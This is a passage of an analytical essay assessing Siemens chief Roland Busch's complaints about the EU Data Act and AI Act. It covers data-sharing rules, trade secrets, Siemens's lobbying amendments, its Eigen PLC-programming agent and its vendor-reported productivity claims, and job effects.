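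The Commission appointed Siemens chairman Jim Hagemann Snabe as its envoy for industrial AI after the May deal, so his appointment cannot explain the exemption, but it does overlap with the negotiations on the Data Act. Forty-one centre-left members of Parliament objected and asked the Commission to publish his mandate and declaration of interests and to explain how it would prevent privileged access, as Bertuzzi reported in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*. The Commission saw no conflict of interest. It said that the post would end on 31 March 2027 and that Snabe had agreed to suspend his seats on the advisory boards of Google Cloud and C3.ai. Four watchdog groups also complained in June, citing among other positions his seat on the board of Bloom Energy, which supplies power equipment to data centres. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints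 against EU institutions, opened an inquiry on 10 September 2026. By then the Commission had not answered the groups, according to Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026), *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*.

### The Data Act and a packaging machine

The AI omnibus did not address Busch's complaints about data. To see what the Data Act requires, suppose a manufacturer sells a packaging machine to a food factory. Sensors record the temperature of the sealing bars, the motor speeds and every jam, and the machine sends this data to the manufacturer.

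The factory, as the user, gets the readings free, along with the information needed to interpret them. If the factory asks the manufacturer to send them to an independent repair firm, the manufacturer can charge that firm a reasonable fee. Neither the factory nor the repair firm may use the data to develop a competing machine. The manufacturer does not have to share the results its software produces by analysing the readings.

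The manufacturer needs a contract before it can use the non-personal readings itself. This can be a clause in the sales contract, subject to the Act's limits on unfair terms. Even with a contract, the manufacturer may not use the readings to learn about the factory's finances or production methods in a way that would hurt the factory's market position.

Data that would reveal trade secrets is not automatically exempt from sharing. If the temperature readings would reveal how the manufacturer gets a reliable seal on very thin film, the manufacturer must first identify the secret and try to agree with the factory on ways to keep it confidential. If the factory refuses or breaks the agreement, the manufacturer may withhold the secret data. If the factory cooperates, the manufacturer may refuse only in exceptional circumstances, by showing that serious economic damage is highly likely despite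 those precautions. It must give its reasons in writing and notify the authorities, and the factory can challenge the refusal.

ADVANT Nctm's *Trade secrets and the Digital Omnibus* explains that this last test is hard to meet because the manufacturer has to prove harm before it has disclosed anything. Busch's complaint about the burden of proof is therefore reasonable. The Act protects trade secrets, but mostly through confidentiality agreements, and a manufacturer cannot recover a secret once it has leaked.

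### What Siemens wants changed

In its position paper of 22 June 2026, Siemens proposed amendments that would remove most of these rules for trade between companies:

| Subject | Data Act today | Siemens's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | They have a legal right to the data from their machines | No such right; companies agree access by contract |
| Manufacturer's own use | Only under a contract with the user | A right to use non-personal data and pass it to others for commercial purposes |
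| Trade secrets | Share them under confidentiality measures, with narrow grounds for refusal | No duty to share secrets, or data that could reveal them, without an agreement |
| Cloud switching | Providers must let customers leave without undue obstacles | No switching rules between businesses, or at least none for customised software |

The first amendment would make much of the rest unnecessary. If the rules on product data no longer applied between businesses, the packaging-machine manufacturer would need no special right to use the factory's readings and no exemption for trade secrets. The amendments granting these would matter mainly if lawmakers rejected the first.

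Siemens argues that companies already share industrial data through contracts, and that business markets lack the imbalance of power between a large provider and a consumer. This may be true when Siemens deals with a carmaker. A small food factory has less choice, especially after it has bought a machine, because replacing it would cost far more than paying the manufacturer's repair prices. The factory's right to the machine's data lets it bring in a competing repair firm. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, opposes the wider reform and wants any final text to preserve users' control and fair competition.

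Siemens also wants to end the duty to send data directly to third parties, arguing that business users can already obtain the data and pass them on themselves. But that right comes from the same chapter of the Data Act that Siemens wants to exclude business users from. If lawmakers accepted both proposals, the food factory could get data to its repair firm only if its contract with the manufacturer allowed it.

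Siemens's argument about foreign competition is partly right. The company says that rivals outside the EU can train AI on product data freely, while European manufacturers must negotiate with each customer and may get incomplete datasets. But the Data Act also applies to foreign manufacturers that sell connected products in the EU. An American or Chinese manufacturer has an advantage only to the extent that more of its machines are outside Europe, and Siemens can also collect data abroad under local rules.

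The paper is more persuasive on the cost of compliance. Siemens says a modern train or building may contain thousands of sensors, and that for each signal it must check how the data are captured, whether they include personal data and how to provide secure access. It predicts manufacturers will respond by installing fewer sensors. It gives no figures for the cost, but the problem is plausible, and lawmakers could reduce it without abolishing customers' rights.

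The trade-secret amendment would be hard to limit. Almost any detailed reading from a machine could reveal something about its design, so a manufacturer could withhold much of what a repairer needs by calling it a trade secret. Like Siemens, the Czech industry confederation SP ČR (2026) calls for excluding trade secrets from the Data Act, arguing that proving economic harm case by case creates uncertainty and work.

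On cloud services, Siemens argues that customised industrial software takes years to pay for itself, so investing in it is risky if customers can leave at short notice. The Commission has proposed a partial exemption for customised services under contracts signed by 12 September 2025. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) reports that two parliamentary committees want to delete the exemption because they fear it would lock in customers and tempt providers to relabel standard products as custom-made.

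### Is machine data treated like personal data?

In its paper, Siemens goes further than Busch did at the Hanover fair, claiming that the Data Act treats product data "even stricter" than personal data. The claim is correct on one point. EU data-protection law sometimes lets a company use personal data without consent or a contract if it has a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's rights. The Data Act gives manufacturers no such option for non-personal data, so they need a contract even to study the temperature of a sealing bar.

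In most other respects the law is much looser for machine data than for personal data. The food factory can sell its readings or let the manufacturer use them for many purposes, and neither company has to delete them at an individual's request. The Data Act is also meant to divide the commercial value of data between the manufacturer and the user, rather than to protect people's privacy as data-protection rules do. Busch's comparison therefore supports an argument for giving manufacturers a limited right to use the data, for instance to improve their own machines, but not for removing the factory's right to obtain it.

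### The data omnibus

The Commission proposed the data omnibus on the same day as the AI omnibus. The main change for manufacturers is that they could also refuse access to data when there is a high risk that a trade secret would reach companies in, or controlled from, countries with weaker legal protection. The packaging-machine manufacturer could refuse on this ground if the repair firm had an owner in such a country. The proposal would also limit public bodies' access to company data almost entirely to emergencies, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*. Busch and Klein had asked for something similar in 2023.

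The member states disagreed about trade secrets. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reported that Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Portugal and Austria wanted stronger protection. Czechia objected in written comments to the Council of the European Union that the draft applied the exemptions so widely that it undermined the Data Act's main principles. In Parliament, the legal affairs committee's draft opinion would keep refusal to share data as "a measure of last resort" (European Parliament (2026)). The consumer protection committee's draft would also require the authorities to review every refusal quickly. None of the positions Simmons & Simmons described in July included the general exemption for business customers that Siemens wants.

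The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, Germany partly because it had wanted the effects assessed first, according to Rudl (2026), *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Parliament was due to settle its own position in February 2027, after which the two institutions could start negotiating, but that date is now in doubt. The Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in *Digital Omnibus* on 7 December 2026 that Parliament had paused its talks because of divisions within its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party. Until the institutions agree, manufacturers must follow the Data Act as it stands.

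## What Siemens's products, spending and business surveys show

Busch's economic case starts with industrial AI, which he called the "opportunity of the century" in the dpa interview of November 2026. He said that industrial AI needs data and deep knowledge of particular industries, and that Europe has both. He wants Europe to put all its resources into it.

### Does Europe have an advantage?

The best argument for Busch's view is that industrial data, unlike the text that chatbots learn from, cannot be collected from the internet. Peter Koerte of Siemens told Forsdick that Europe's drug, car and chemical companies have built up such data over decades. Siemens is also well placed to work with these companies. Busch says its controls run a third of the world's manufacturing lines.

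He also argues that general-purpose models cannot replace these data. In *Siemens CEO Roland Busch’s mission to automate everything*, a February 2026 interview with The Verge, he said Siemens had asked a large language model to find product faults in images, with mediocre results. Siemens then trained the model on a small number of real faults and on artificial examples based on them, which Busch said helped much more than switching to a better general model. He expects language models to keep improving but never to be good enough for the factory floor without such training, though stronger models could prove him wrong.

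One weakness in the argument is that Europe's industrial data belong to thousands of companies, many of which don't want to share them, and not only because of EU law. Busch said at a Siemens summit in Beijing in March 2026 that some Chinese partners also hesitated to provide factory data, according to the trade publication All About Industries.

Europe is also short of the investment and researchers that industrial AI needs. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $20.9 billion in Europe, according to Stanford University figures that Forsdick cites. American institutions employ 59% of the world's elite AI researchers. Siemens itself depends on foreign technology. Busch told The Verge that the company adapts other companies' large language models and does not build its own.

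Other countries are also working to bring AI into manufacturing. China has six million manufacturing companies, and its government is pushing them to adopt AI quickly. In the United States, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos has started a company, Prometheus, that uses AI to help engineers design and make products such as cars and jet engines.

Busch is probably right that Europe has a better chance in industrial AI than in building chatbots. But an opportunity for Siemens is not always an opportunity for Europe, because if customers trust Siemens with their data, it can also train and sell its models in Texas or Beijing.

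### The CES keynotes

Siemens has twice presented its plans in a keynote at CES, the annual technology fair in Las Vegas. The January 2024 keynote was about the "industrial metaverse", which Busch described as a virtual world, almost indistinguishable from reality, where people and AI solve real problems together. According to Siemens (2024), the main announcements were a Sony headset, due later that year, for designing products in 3D with Siemens software, and a link between Amazon's AI service Bedrock and Mendix, Siemens's tool for building apps with little code. The customer examples included the Formula One team Red Bull Racing, the prosthetics maker Unlimited Tomorrow and the food company Blendhub. Siemens gave no measured results for any of them.

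By January 2026 Siemens was mainly promoting industrial AI, though it had not entirely dropped the metaverse. Its main new product, Digital Twin Composer, combines digital twins with live data from a plant so that engineers can see how a change would affect the plant. Siemens (2026) planned to start selling it in mid-2026. The company also announced nine AI assistants for its industrial software, one of which automates compliance work, and a project to give factory workers spoken guidance through Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. Siemens and the chipmaker Nvidia promised to build an "industrial AI operating system" covering everything from product design to supply chains.

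This time there were numbers. The food and drinks company PepsiCo was using Digital Twin Composer to plan changes at some of its American factories and warehouses, and Siemens reported these results:

- a 20% increase in throughput, the amount a site handles in a given time, on the first deployment
- up to 90% of potential problems found before anyone changed the real site
- capital spending 10% to 15% lower
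- "nearly 100 percent design validation"

These claims may be true, but they are Siemens's account of its own product, and the company did not say who measured the results, how many sites they came from or what it compared them with. The throughput figure is the easiest to check, because PepsiCo can count what leaves a warehouse before and after the changes. The 90% figure is harder to interpret, because working out what share of the problems a simulation found requires knowing how many it missed, and some of those appear only after the changes have been made.

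### What reliable AI means in a factory

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, partly because it picks its words with some randomness. This variation is harmless and often useful in a chatbot, but a valve in a plant that should close at a certain pressure must close every time. Busch told dpa that the difficulty is to solve industrial tasks predictably with a technology that can give different results for the same input. At an event in Washington in August 2026 he went further, saying that AI on the shop floor "has to be deterministic", according to Washington AI Network's *Siemens AG CEO Roland Busch is Racing to Build AI’s Physical Foundation* (2026).

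A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. This alone does not make it safe, because it could fail to detect a worker in the same way every time. A factory needs a system that is right almost every time and fails safely when it is wrong.

Even a very accurate system can fall short of this, because errors add up over a long task. If a task has 100 independent steps that must all succeed, and the system gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing the task is about 37% (0.99^100).

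| Each step is right | All 100 steps are right |
|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 37% of the time |
| 99.9% of the time | 90% of the time |
| 99.99% of the time | 99% of the time |

Busch told The Verge that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions) find the right fix for a production problem 60% to 70% of the time with an ordinary language model, and about 95% or more after training on industrial data. He did not say how Siemens had tested this. An agent that was right 95% of the time at each step would get through 20 steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time. That figure is a rough guide, because real steps are not equally hard and one mistake often causes the next.

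Checking helps a lot. If the agent gets 1% of steps wrong, but a check catches nine out of ten mistakes and the agent corrects them, the error rate falls to 0.1% and the chance of getting all 100 steps right rises from 37% to 90%.

### How Eigen writes control code

Siemens's best-known attempt to solve this problem is the Eigen Engineering Agent, which went on sale in April 2026. It programs the small, rugged computers, called programmable logic controllers (PLCs), that run machines by reading sensors and switching motors and valves. Engineers program Siemens's PLCs in TIA Portal, software with more than 600,000 users.

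Suppose an engineer wants to add a station to a production line, with a conveyor that stops when a box reaches a sensor. From the descriptions by Siemens and Washington AI Network, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. The engineer describes the task in ordinary language.
2. Eigen reads the existing TIA Portal project, including its blocks of code, its settings and how the components relate to one another.
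3. It splits the task into smaller steps, such as setting up the sensor, writing the code that stops the conveyor and adding a button to the operator's screen.
4. It carries out the steps one by one and compiles the code, meaning that it translates the code into a form the controller can run.
5. It compares the result with the project's requirements, corrects what is wrong and tries again.
6. It hands the finished work to the engineer for review.

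In June 2026 Siemens extended Eigen to earlier parts of the job. According to Siemens (2026), it can now read electrical design files, look for inconsistencies, and fix them or flag them for the engineer. In Siemens's example, it could detect that the wiring plan and the control program use different names for the same sensor. It can also set up a whole new project from a plain-language description of a machine.

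This design addresses much of Busch's worry about unpredictable AI. Eigen may write the program differently from one attempt to the next, but it does so before the conveyor moves. Once the engineer has approved a version and loaded it, the controller runs that same program every time.

However, compiling catches code that breaks the rules of the programming language, but not valid code that does the wrong thing. If Eigen's code uses the wrong sensor to stop the conveyor, Eigen may make the same mistake when it checks its own work. The engineer's review is therefore essential, and it takes skill. Busch said a similar task, programming a robot to weld a car door, normally needs a trained engineer and now takes minutes. By Siemens's own description, someone still has to judge the result.

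#### The productivity figures

Siemens says Eigen makes engineering work up to 50% more efficient. At the launch, Siemens (2026) also said Eigen works two to five times faster than people working by hand and improves the quality of solutions by up to 80%. By June, Siemens had dropped "up to" from the quality figure. All these figures come from Siemens, which did not explain how it measured quality or whether the time savings account for the engineer's review.

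Speed on one task is also a poor measure of time saved across a whole job. If an engineer spends 40% of the week on tasks that Eigen does five times faster, the saving is 32% of the week, minus the time spent checking Eigen's work.

The customers' accounts are more concrete but just as selective. The American company Prism Systems, according to Siemens, cut the time it takes to create and import some control code to seconds. A car-industry supplier shortened the training of new engineers from weeks to days because they could ask Eigen how a project worked. More than 100 companies in 19 countries took part in the pilot. Siemens gave the same numbers for Eigen's users in June, so they do not show whether many others have bought it since.

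Eigen, one of Siemens's most prominent AI products, seems to be exempt from the strictest requirements of the AI Act, the law Busch blames for holding industrial AI back. It is a tool for engineers and not part of the finished machine, so it would probably not count as a high-risk system even if it wrote code for a conveyor near workers. The machine's manufacturer would still be responsible for the machine's safety.

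### Jobs and other risks

Busch told The Verge that an automated factory needs fewer people for the same output, and that the number needed will keep falling. He thinks this is acceptable because ageing countries such as Germany, Japan and China will run short of workers, and factory workers could move to jobs that are harder to automate, such as those in health care. He advises young people who don't enjoy mathematics or physics to consider plumbing or another skilled trade.

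The interviewer, Nilay Patel, asked who would buy the cars if nobody had a job. Busch replied that automation makes the economy grow, which raises average income, and that trained workers and engineers replace some manual workers. This answers only part of the question, because average income can rise while the people who lost factory jobs become poorer, and a 55-year-old machine operator may not be able to become an engineer or a nurse. Patel also worried that the remaining workers would merely be the hands of an all-seeing AI. Busch gave an example close to that, in which an agent works out why a production line has stopped and tells a worker, through smart glasses, which part to replace.

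In Washington in August, Busch stressed that jobs would be different rather than fewer, and said the United States lacked training. In November he complained to dpa that Germans respond to new technology by worrying about jobs, while people in China ask what is new. He wants more attention paid to the advantages of AI, such as the chance to eliminate diseases.

Busch called the current spending on AI the biggest bet on technology in history, but said it was not a bubble built on borrowed money, because much of it comes from companies with large cash flows, trend reported. *Siemens-Chef Busch* (Küfner, 2026) reports that in November he still expected no crisis, though he thought cheaper Chinese models could cause market corrections. Siemens sells equipment to data centres, so it benefits if the spending continues.

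Busch is not known to have commented in these interviews on the danger that people could lose control of advanced AI. The interviews were mostly about business, so his silence is weak evidence of his views. In June 2023, however, he signed an open letter that accepted the need for safety tests before the release of new models.

### Where the €1 billion goes

Busch's threat at the Hanover fair concerned €1 billion for industrial AI that Siemens had announced in November 2025. Forsdick reported in October 2026 that Siemens planned to invest more than €1 billion over the next three years. Spread over three years, €1 billion is about €330 million a year, while Busch said Siemens spends roughly $6.5 billion a year on research and development. Even if all the AI money went to the United States, it would be a small part of that spending.

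Siemens's announcements about Eigen, which the €1 billion helped to fund, do not break the money down by country. All About Industries wrote that Siemens had announced the investment "at home", while Busch said in April that most of it would go to the United States. The AI investment is separate from the roughly $1 billion that Siemens has put into American manufacturing capacity in recent years, including a production line in Fort Worth, Texas. That money pays for factories, so it is not evidence that the AI investment has moved.

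In January 2026 Siemens and Nvidia chose Siemens's electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, as the first model for factories run entirely with AI. Work was due to start that year, and Siemens promised hundreds of AI experts for the wider partnership. When the companies chose Erlangen, the AI Act's original deadlines still stood and the Data Act already applied, so the two laws did not stop Siemens from planning a major project in Europe.

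Siemens also has good reasons to spend in the United States that have nothing to do with EU law:

- **Skills.** Siemens hired its head of data and AI, Vasi Philomin, from Amazon, and a former director of Amazon's cloud business runs its partnerships team from Silicon Valley. Altair and Dotmatics, its two big software purchases, are American too.
- **Partners.** Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon supply much of the technology on which Siemens builds.
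- **Customers.** American data centres are buying large amounts of Siemens equipment, and Busch expects this to continue into 2027 and beyond.
- **Trade policy.** Subsidies and tariffs both reward companies for producing in the United States.

Siemens is investing in China despite the country's strict rules on data. The government restricts the transfer of data abroad but has made exceptions for companies like Siemens, according to All About Industries. Siemens has developed 26 products for the Chinese market and widened its partnership with the cloud provider Alibaba. Busch praised Beijing for at least allowing industrial data to cross borders. His praise suggests that he cares about how rules work in practice, but also that a large enough market can make up for difficult rules.

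Moving development abroad would not free Siemens from EU law either, because an AI system or connected machine sold in Europe has to meet the same rules wherever it was designed. Siemens could still gain by training models on data from American customers, or by launching products in the United States first while it waits for the European rules to settle. Regulation may therefore explain where Siemens tries out new products better than it explains where it employs its researchers.

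### Is regulation the biggest obstacle?

Busch gave no figures when he told dpa that overregulation was the biggest obstacle. In the same interview he said the German government should reform the labour and energy markets, speed up procedures, digitalise and improve training to make the country a world leader in industrial AI. Koerte told Forsdick that Europe's many languages and political systems make it harder for companies to grow, and that hiring AI experts requires unusually high pay. Rewriting the AI Act and the Data Act would do little about any of these problems.

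Ranking the obstacles would require asking many companies what holds them back, as Eurostat, the European Investment Bank and the German digital association Bitkom do in their surveys. Without survey figures to support it, Busch's ranking is the judgement of one executive who is well informed but has an interest in the answer.

Surveys could show how common a complaint is, but the result depends on who responds. A company that considered AI and decided against it can explain that decision, while one that never looked into it may name whatever it has read about. Most businesses are also small and very different from Siemens's customers, so a survey made up mostly of shops and offices is weak evidence about factories.

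A company that reports "legal uncertainty" in a survey may be thinking of data protection, copyright or employment law rather than either law Busch wants rewritten. If companies can choose several answers, the most common one may not be the most serious problem. For example, many might mention legal costs they could afford, while a smaller number give up because they cannot find an engineer.

Such answers also cannot show what would happen if the law changed. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar companies under different rules. The AI omnibus may make this possible, because it removed machinery from the AI Act's direct scope but left medical devices under it. If the Act was a major obstacle, AI investment should grow faster among machine builders than among medical-technology companies, after adjusting for other differences between the industries. But the Commission still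 has to write similar duties into machinery law, and the more closely they match the AI Act's, the less the comparison will reveal.
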